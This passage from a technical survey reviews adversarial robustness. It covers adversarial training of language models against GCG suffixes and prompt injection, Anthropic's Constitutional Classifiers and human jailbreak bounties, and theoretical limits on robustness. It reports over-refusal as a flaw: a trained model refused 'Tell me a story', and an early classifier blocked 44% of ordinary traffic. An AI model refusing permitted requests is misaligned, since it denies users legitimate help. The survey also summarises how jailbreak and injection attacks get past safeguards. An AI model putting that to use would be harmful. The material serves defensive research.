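$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x,s)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x,s)-\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

Here y is a refusal, and x_u and y_u are an ordinary question and its answer. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The third keeps the model from refusing everything.

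Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept nearly the same loss but dropped the search for text. Their method, CAT, adds a small change δᵢ to the embedding E(vᵢ) of each token:

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\ldots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n,\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

The method finds changes to the embeddings in ten gradient steps, much as PGD does for images. The altered embeddings usually don't match any real token, so the model trains on inputs that no typed text could produce.

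Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, changed the activations inside the network instead. If h is the list of activations at some layer and g is the rest of the network, training solves

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(g_\theta(h+\delta^*),\,y\big),\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

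The attacker pushes the model towards ŷ, and the trainer teaches it to answer y anyway. In practice they changed four layers at once.

The continuous methods need less computation than R2D2, but the size of the saving depends on the measure. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the network for each R2D2 attack and 20 for each of their own. Over a whole training run, they calculate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes as their method. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training and that their own method needs 9 times as many, a ratio of more than 700. In GPU hours, the ratio between the same two methods was only about 36, probably because a GPU can test many candidate suffixes at once.

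He, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for classifiers in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They trained language models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and attacked the models with GCG. Compute is measured in trillions of operations per training step.

| Training | Llama 8B: compute | Llama 8B: attack success | Qwen 3B: compute | Qwen 3B: attack success |
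|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | – | 97% | – | 99% |
| Searched text (R2D2) | 3,750 | 58% | 331 | 35% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 185 | 8% | 76 | 35% |
| Activations | 167 | 2% | 66 | 10% |
| Activations, reduced | 140 | 15% | 39 | 26% |

Changing activations took less computation here than searching for text and was more effective, although R2D2 might have improved with more rounds of training. The last row is He and colleagues' method, which computes the attack on a copy of the network with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward layers removed and trains only a small add-on. It saves 30% of the computation on average but loses some robustness. Random suffixes succeeded against the Qwen model trained this way 38% of the time, more often than GCG did. That is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, so the 26% underestimates the worst case.

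*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified transformer with linear attention to suggest why training on embeddings that match no real text should protect against attacks that use real text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value implies that they compared only four models. A hybrid called MixAT adds some text found by search to embedding training and has a similar running time, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

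Models trained this way can also learn to refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when they phrased it as a polite question. It had learned to refuse commands because the harmful prompts in its training data were commands. Standard benchmarks missed this because they did not use the chat format in which the model refuses.

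### Searched text against prompt injection

Searching for text has recently become practical for at least one problem. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore injected instructions. For every training example, one language model proposes eight injections at a time, the model in training responds, and a third model scores how far it obeyed. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, training uses the injection with the best score. Their loss is

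$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x')}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}{\pi_0(\hat y\mid x)}\right)$$

where x is the clean input, x′ the same input with the injection, y the answer to the user's request and ŷ the answer to the injected one. π₀ is the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The standard version of this loss, DPO, gives x′ to the original model too. Chen and colleagues argue that this ties the new model to one that obeys injections. Xhonneux and colleagues had already used the clean input for the original model in one of their 2024 losses, because training was unstable otherwise.

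An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, used DPO to train a model on fixed injections. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 1.8% of the time, but an adaptive attack with up to 800 attempts per input succeeded 89.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 12.3% without lowering the model's average score on ordinary tasks. They tested with a different search method from the one they trained with, which makes the result more convincing.

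Training took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, not counting the computation for the attacking and scoring models, which Chen and colleagues rented from Google. The 19,157 training examples imply about 4.6 million attempts. The researchers reused the injections to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in 7 hours on 8 GPUs. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 80 test cases in which the model acts as an agent using tools, compared with 63 for Meta-SecAlign.

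Chen and colleagues also tried embedding changes, which were faster but did not work well. So although continuous training succeeded against jailbreaks and on film reviews, it does not work as well against every attack on text. The main tests by Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see the model's weights.

### Which side gains more from extra compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when attackers and defenders both get more computation. They made classifiers from Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included detecting spam, classifying film reviews and judging whether an answer is harmless. The main attack, GCG, added ten tokens to the end of each input.

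Larger size alone did not reliably protect models from attacks. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, although every model in the study classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds lowered attack success on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or rose, unlike in early adversarial training for images. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because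 each round takes more.

To compare the two sides, the researchers calculated how much attack computation A it takes to succeed 2% of the time after a given amount D of adversarial training. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the points for each model lie close to a straight line, so

$$A\propto D^{\,s}$$

For spam, s was below 1 at every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. With an s of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker would need only 1.4 times as much computation as before.

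This compares growth rates rather than totals. A developer trains the filter once, while an attacker has to run GCG again for every email. The lines for larger models also lie higher relative to the compute used for training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues, but they are extrapolating from models of up to 12 billion parameters. They also trained on GCG, so the comparison leaves out continuous methods, which take less compute and could favour the defender.

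The protection also worked against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds text at the end. When the added text was near the end but not at it, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones lost much of it. When the text was at the start, no model was reliably robust.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses classifiers to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads the model's answer as it appears and can stop it at any token.

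The training data come from a "constitution", a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase them or apply known jailbreak styles, and a language model writes further attacks. Developers add harmless text from other sources to reduce false alarms. When a new danger appears, they can edit the constitution and generate new data. Unlike PGD training, this method does not search for the worst input to the current classifier at each step.

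In the main human test, Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. No reported method got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and none got more than five answers at full detail.

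But that classifier refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so nobody could have deployed it. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version covered only chemical weapons. The human testers never attacked it, so their results don't show how well a classifier with such a low refusal rate resists human attackers.

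Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further testing had exposed weaknesses in judging prompts and answers separately, so the new "exchange" classifier judges each answer together with its prompt. This took 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they put a smaller classifier first and sent only the conversations it flagged as suspicious, about 10%, to the larger one.

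The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that Claude already computes while writing its answer. For a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier of only 4 billion parameters. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then averages the two scores with nearly equal weights.

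Training the probe raised a problem, because each label describes a whole conversation while the probe has to judge every token. A harmful answer may start with harmless sentences, and an ordinary loss would penalise the probe for calling them harmless. Cunningham and colleagues give the loss at token t the weight

$$w_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'}e^{z_{t'}}}$$

where z_t is the probe's score for harm, averaged over 16 tokens. A point with a score of −4 gets about a thousandth of the weight of one with a score of 3, so the harmless opening hardly counts.

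The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Relative compute | Serious breaches | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
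| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly saves computation. If the old design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but their retrained version of the old design already had a rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement did not come from the new design.

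The gain in robustness is less certain. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious breaches on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. Nobody in the programme found one for the two classifiers in sequence either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Like robust accuracy under a fixed attack, human testers' failure to find a jailbreak can only overestimate how secure a system is.

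### More computation at answering time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without any adversarial training for the tasks. For many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in smaller open models, but longer reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see the reasoning steps.

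Altered images were one of the exceptions. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that such images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time at the highest amount of reasoning tested. They propose that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to the training data. If a model can't make sense of an altered image, more reasoning won't help it apply its instructions to that image.

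To test this, the researchers told three image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture, then used PGD to make them repeat an insult written there. The instruction did not protect a model without adversarial training. On the model with the most adversarial training, it raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, making the insult much less likely. A separate reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers made its image-processing part more robust. Adversarial training and longer reasoning therefore seem to work better together. The same pattern is plausible for text, but the researchers tested only attacks on images here.

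### Certificates for text

Certificates for text usually limit the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Interval bounds cannot handle insertions or deletions, because they need inputs of fixed length. Even for replacements, a box that covers every possible character at every position contains every text of that length, so it gives no useful certificate. Most interval methods therefore assume that the attacker can only replace words with synonyms from a short list.

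*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) instead bounds how much one character edit can change the gap between two class scores. If one edit can change the gap by at most G and the gap is m, the predicted class stays the same for up to m/G edits, rounded down. For example, with a gap of 2.5 and G = 1, it stays the same for up to two edits. The method takes a single pass through the network, but it applies only to convolutional classifiers. It certified 38.80% of texts in a news dataset against one character edit and 13.93% against two.

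Randomised smoothing works with any model. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words, replaces them with similar ones and takes a vote over the resulting predictions, which gives certificates against word substitutions. Huang and colleagues delete random tokens, which also covers insertions. They report that the median number of texts their certificate covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each further replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to only about five more edits.

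Such budgets are too small for the attacks in this section. To certify a classifier against a ten-token suffix like those Howe and colleagues used, a method with a fixed deletion rate would have to delete more than 93% of every text, even if all the votes agreed. A jailbreak or a prompt injection can be hundreds of tokens long.

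## What theory says robustness must cost

The drawbacks described so far were observed in experiments, and a better method might avoid them. Researchers have also proved lower limits on the training data, computation and network size that robustness requires, and on the accuracy lost on unaltered inputs. Unlike the limits of interval bounds and smoothing covered above, these apply to broad families of methods. Each proof rests on assumptions about the data, the attacker or the classifier that may not hold for real images and emails.

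### Training data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) assumes two equally common classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The noise in each feature has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). The attacker can change every feature by up to ε.

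Under these assumptions, one training example is enough to reach an ordinary error of 1%. Reaching a robust error of 1% takes about ε²√d examples, up to a constant factor. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, no learner can achieve a robust error much better than guessing, however much computation it uses. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs roughly √d times as much data as ordinary learning.

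For example, suppose there are 10,000 features, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner sees one example of class +1 and uses its features as the weights of a linear classifier. New examples of that class score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so fewer than one in 10,000 scores below zero. But the absolute weights add up to about 40,700, most of it noise. An attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower every score by half that sum, or about 20,350, which fools the classifier almost every time. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise partly cancels and the absolute weights add up to about 15,000. The attack then lowers scores by only about 7,500, and the error under attack is about 0.5%.

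The number of examples needed to average out the noise grows with σ². With 100 times as many features, one example would still be enough for ordinary accuracy even if σ² were ten times larger, but robust accuracy would then take about ten times as many examples as before.

The proof of the lower limit applies to any learner. After n examples, the learner's best descriptions of classes +1 and −1 are Gaussian distributions of the same shape, centred at some point z and at −z. With few examples, every entry of z is small. If no entry exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from examples in class +1 and add it to those in class −1, which makes the two distributions identical.

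The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature back to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and rounding greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on them. It made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

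The extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) reach this result in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* by splitting robust error into two parts, much as TRADES does. Only one part depends on labels. This fits the large gains from generated images on CIFAR-10, although those images have labels.

### Which distributions allow robust learning

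Learning theorists often look for guarantees that hold for every distribution of inputs. The number of examples such a guarantee requires depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules the learner chooses from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with d features, it is d + 1.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define an adversarial version of the VC dimension that counts a classifier as wrong on any input where the attacker can change its answer. They prove that for linear classifiers on d features, this dimension is still d + 1 when the attacker has an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or similar budget. The usual VC guarantee therefore requires no more training data with an attacker than without one.

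This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result. The classes they study are unusually easy to learn without an attacker, while a guarantee for every distribution has to cover the hardest ones, so it requires a number of examples that grows with d even without an attacker. Cullina and colleagues compare the learned classifier only with the best linear one under attack, which may itself perform poorly. For other classes of rules, they show that the adversarial dimension can be much larger or much smaller than the ordinary one.

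Theoretical results also depend on how an error is defined. Most researchers assume that an altered input keeps its original label. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) instead assumes that a true rule labels every possible input, and counts an error if the classifier disagrees with that rule on any input the attacker can reach. Under this definition, unless the class of possible rules is trivial, no learner can learn robustly under every distribution of inputs, even if the attacker can change only one bit. This is because two rules might agree on all the training inputs but differ on inputs one bit away.

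Robust learning can require many examples even when the data come from a natural distribution. Suppose a rule flags an input only if 20 particular features are all present, and each feature is present half the time. The rule flags about one input in a million, so a training set of a few thousand examples will probably contain no flagged inputs. Yet an attacker who can add ten features can turn 59% of all inputs into flagged ones, and the training set gives no way to identify which. Gourdeau proved that the number of examples must grow at least as fast as 2^ρ, where ρ is the number of features the attacker can change.

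Robust learning of these rules becomes feasible if inputs that differ in one bit have similar probabilities and the attacker's budget grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of features. With 1,000 features, that means a budget of around ten bits. Letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs near its training examples does not remove the exponential growth. Robust learning becomes possible for every distribution with a stronger kind of help, in which the learner proposes a classifier and receives a counterexample, if one exists, from anywhere within the attacker's reach. If the search for counterexamples covers a smaller region than the attacker can reach, the guarantee fails for many classes of rules.

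### When the learner has to leave its class of rules

A proper learner always outputs a rule from the class it started with. Adversarial training is proper because the developer fixes a network design and searches only for its weights. Without an attacker, proper learning is enough whenever the class has a finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that proper learning can fail under attack, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1.

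A small version of the construction has 30 inputs, far enough apart that the attacker can't change two of them into the same point. The correct label is always +1. Each rule in the class gives the correct label everywhere except at ten weak points, each within the attacker's reach of a different input. No two rules share a weak point. The data come from only 20 of the inputs, chosen so that one rule has no weak points within the attacker's reach of them.

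Suppose the learner has seen ten of the 20 inputs that occur in the data. The other ten are among 20 inputs it has not seen, and it cannot tell which ones they are. It can choose a rule whose ten weak points are all near unseen inputs. On average, five of those weak points will be near inputs that occur, for a robust error of 25%. More examples would solve this small problem, but the full class contains a larger version of it for every sample size.

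A learner that may choose a rule outside the class can take a majority vote of three rules. Since no two share a weak point, at most one is wrong at any point, and the vote is always right. Montasser and colleagues proved that a more elaborate vote works for any attacker and any class with a finite VC dimension. The number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with that dimension, and the method has to find rules that are exactly robust on small sets of examples, which is impractical for large networks. Their theorem about learners that must stay within the class shows that finding the most robust network of a given design on the training data is not always enough. They built the class in that proof to make such learners fail, so the theorem does not show that adversarial training fails on images for this reason.

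### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

A learner may have enough data and still be unable to find a robust classifier in a reasonable time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that for many tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited computation can find one from relatively few examples. They then constructed a task where a robust classifier exists and a simple linear classifier works well without an attacker. They proved that no efficient learner that uses only averages over the data, such as the average gradient, can find a robust classifier for this task.

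*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended this to all efficient learners, assuming that a standard kind of cryptography is secure. In its task, a robust classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes tasks where robust classifiers exist but running them is computationally inefficient.

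Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs tasks where many inputs can be changed to fool the classifier, but an attacker with limited computation can rarely find those changes.

These tasks are all artificial, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way. But they show that efficient training cannot always find a robust classifier, even when one exists and there is enough data.

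### Network size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data. They make three assumptions:

- The network's output depends smoothly on its p weights, and the weights are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a limited rate of change gives nearly the same output on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussians and spheres have this property, and mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.
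- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits the n training examples more closely than the noise level.

The network's Lipschitz constant, its fastest rate of change, must then be at least about

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the noise. Here the inputs are scaled to a typical length of about 1. Fitting n examples at all takes about n weights, but fitting them with a rate of change near 1 takes about nd.

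The proof uses isoperimetry to show that a function with rate L, chosen in advance, has only about an e^(−nd/L²) chance of fitting n random labels. A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

The factor d depends on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and gets a much weaker limit. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, replaces it with a milder condition that lets outputs stray from their average more often. The original limit then holds only for networks with fewer than about 16 weights per training example. For larger networks, Peter proves a weaker limit and shows that some distributions allow the lower rate of change. The table applies each limit to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images,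 which have 3,072 colour values each. It ignores constants and logarithms, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Assumption about the inputs | Limit on the rate of change | Weights for a rate near 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 154 million |
| Peter's condition, large networks | n√d/p | 2.8 million |
| Any bounded distribution | √(n/p) | 50,000 |

Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to real data, an exercise they called highly speculative. For d, they used a guess at the number of directions in which images vary, which is far smaller than the number of pixels. For MNIST, the law then required 1 to 10 million weights, while Mądry and colleagues' experiments had needed between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, it required 10 to 100 billion, far more than any robust network had at the time. But Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate that ImageNet images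 vary in only about 40 directions, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million weights.

The law does not guarantee that a large network will be robust, and Peter cites work on a simple type of network that stays fragile at any size. The law concerns only how closely a network fits its training data, so it does not limit accuracy on new images. As Bubeck and Sellke point out, it does not apply if a developer stops training before the network fits the noise. It also concerns smoothness over all inputs, measured in ℓ2, while most image tests use small ℓ∞ changes around real photographs. Experimental scaling laws for adversarial training also show that larger networks help, but that evidence is separate from the law.

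### Accuracy on unaltered inputs

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited data. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

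With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average is centred at 0.03y with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the centre to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature is ±1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

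No classifier can combine the two advantages. Suppose one is 99% accurate on unaltered inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these, because its total error is 1%. On the rest, it has to follow the weak features. The attacker takes an input whose strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier follows the weak features on at least four fifths of such inputs, so it classifies at most a fifth of the attacked ones correctly. Inputs whose strong feature is right make up 95% of the total, so the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19%.

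In this task, any classifier with an ordinary error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Robust accuracy is therefore limited to 76% when ordinary accuracy is 96%, and to 95% when ordinary accuracy is 95%.

### Are the classes in real datasets too close together?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that common image datasets are not like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (which uses some of the ImageNet classes).

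| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training images | Usual attack budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is the largest change an attacker can make, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so after a change of size r it is still within r of its own class and no closer than r to any other.

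In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the classes overlap because Gaussian noise has no limit, and the attacker can shift each weak feature by the full distance between the two class averages. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy on images comes from current training methods. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to TRADES narrowed the gap between its accuracy on attacked training and test images from 43 to 26 points. Dropout also raised TRADES's robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%, but it did not improve robust accuracy with plain adversarial training.

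The theorem is far from practical, because its perfect classifier needs to know every possible image of each class. Comparing new images only with the training images is a different, much weaker method. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances in a finite dataset do not prove that the classes are separate everywhere.

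The distance between photographs of different classes is also a poor guide to how much an image can change before people stop seeing its original class. Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of CIFAR-10 images that people no longer recognized as their original class after a change of 8/255 (about 0.03), even though the nearest photograph of another class is at least 0.21 away. Still, today's best robust CIFAR-10 networks lose little clean accuracy, so most of the loss in early robust networks was avoidable.

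### Do networks accept too many kinds of images?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric reason why robustness is hard to achieve. They consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in nearly every direction, almost any image will be close to it, and a small change to a picture of a dog will be enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

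They sample the set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is 90% confident. Then they calculate how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' main directions, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The ratio is 4 when four directions have equal variance, and about 1.06 when one direction has 97% of the variance and three others have 1% each. A second measure compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for the networks.

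The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. It was above 130,000 for an ordinary ImageNet network, compared with about 20 for photographs. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Random noise was also further from the sets with lower ratios. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These came from classes with ratios between 80 and 307.

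The correlation is clear, but part of it may come from how Salvatore and colleagues sample. If a tiny change to random noise makes a network 90% confident, the resulting sample is still nearly random noise, which varies in every direction. A robust network needs a larger change, so its samples can become more alike. The participation ratio may therefore partly measure how easily small changes alter the network's output, which robust accuracy already measures. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly.

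The comparison with people is even weaker, because Salvatore and colleagues used photographs of cats instead of measuring which images people would accept as cats. The photographs are a much smaller set, which leaves out drawings, noisy pictures and other images people would recognise. People still see a cat if every colour value changes slightly and independently, so the set of images they accept also extends in all 3,072 directions, though perhaps only a short way in most of them.

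Salvatore and colleagues also derive the link between dimension and distance in a simplified model, where the set is an ellipsoid and the starting image is random. The squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a squared length of at most 3, so the model explains why the distance shrinks but not why attacks succeed within the usual budget.

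The study excluded networks that hide their gradients, and sampling failed for one class of Bartoldson and colleagues' leading network. None of the 18 networks had been trained to lower the dimension of these sets, so it is unknown whether doing so would improve robustness.
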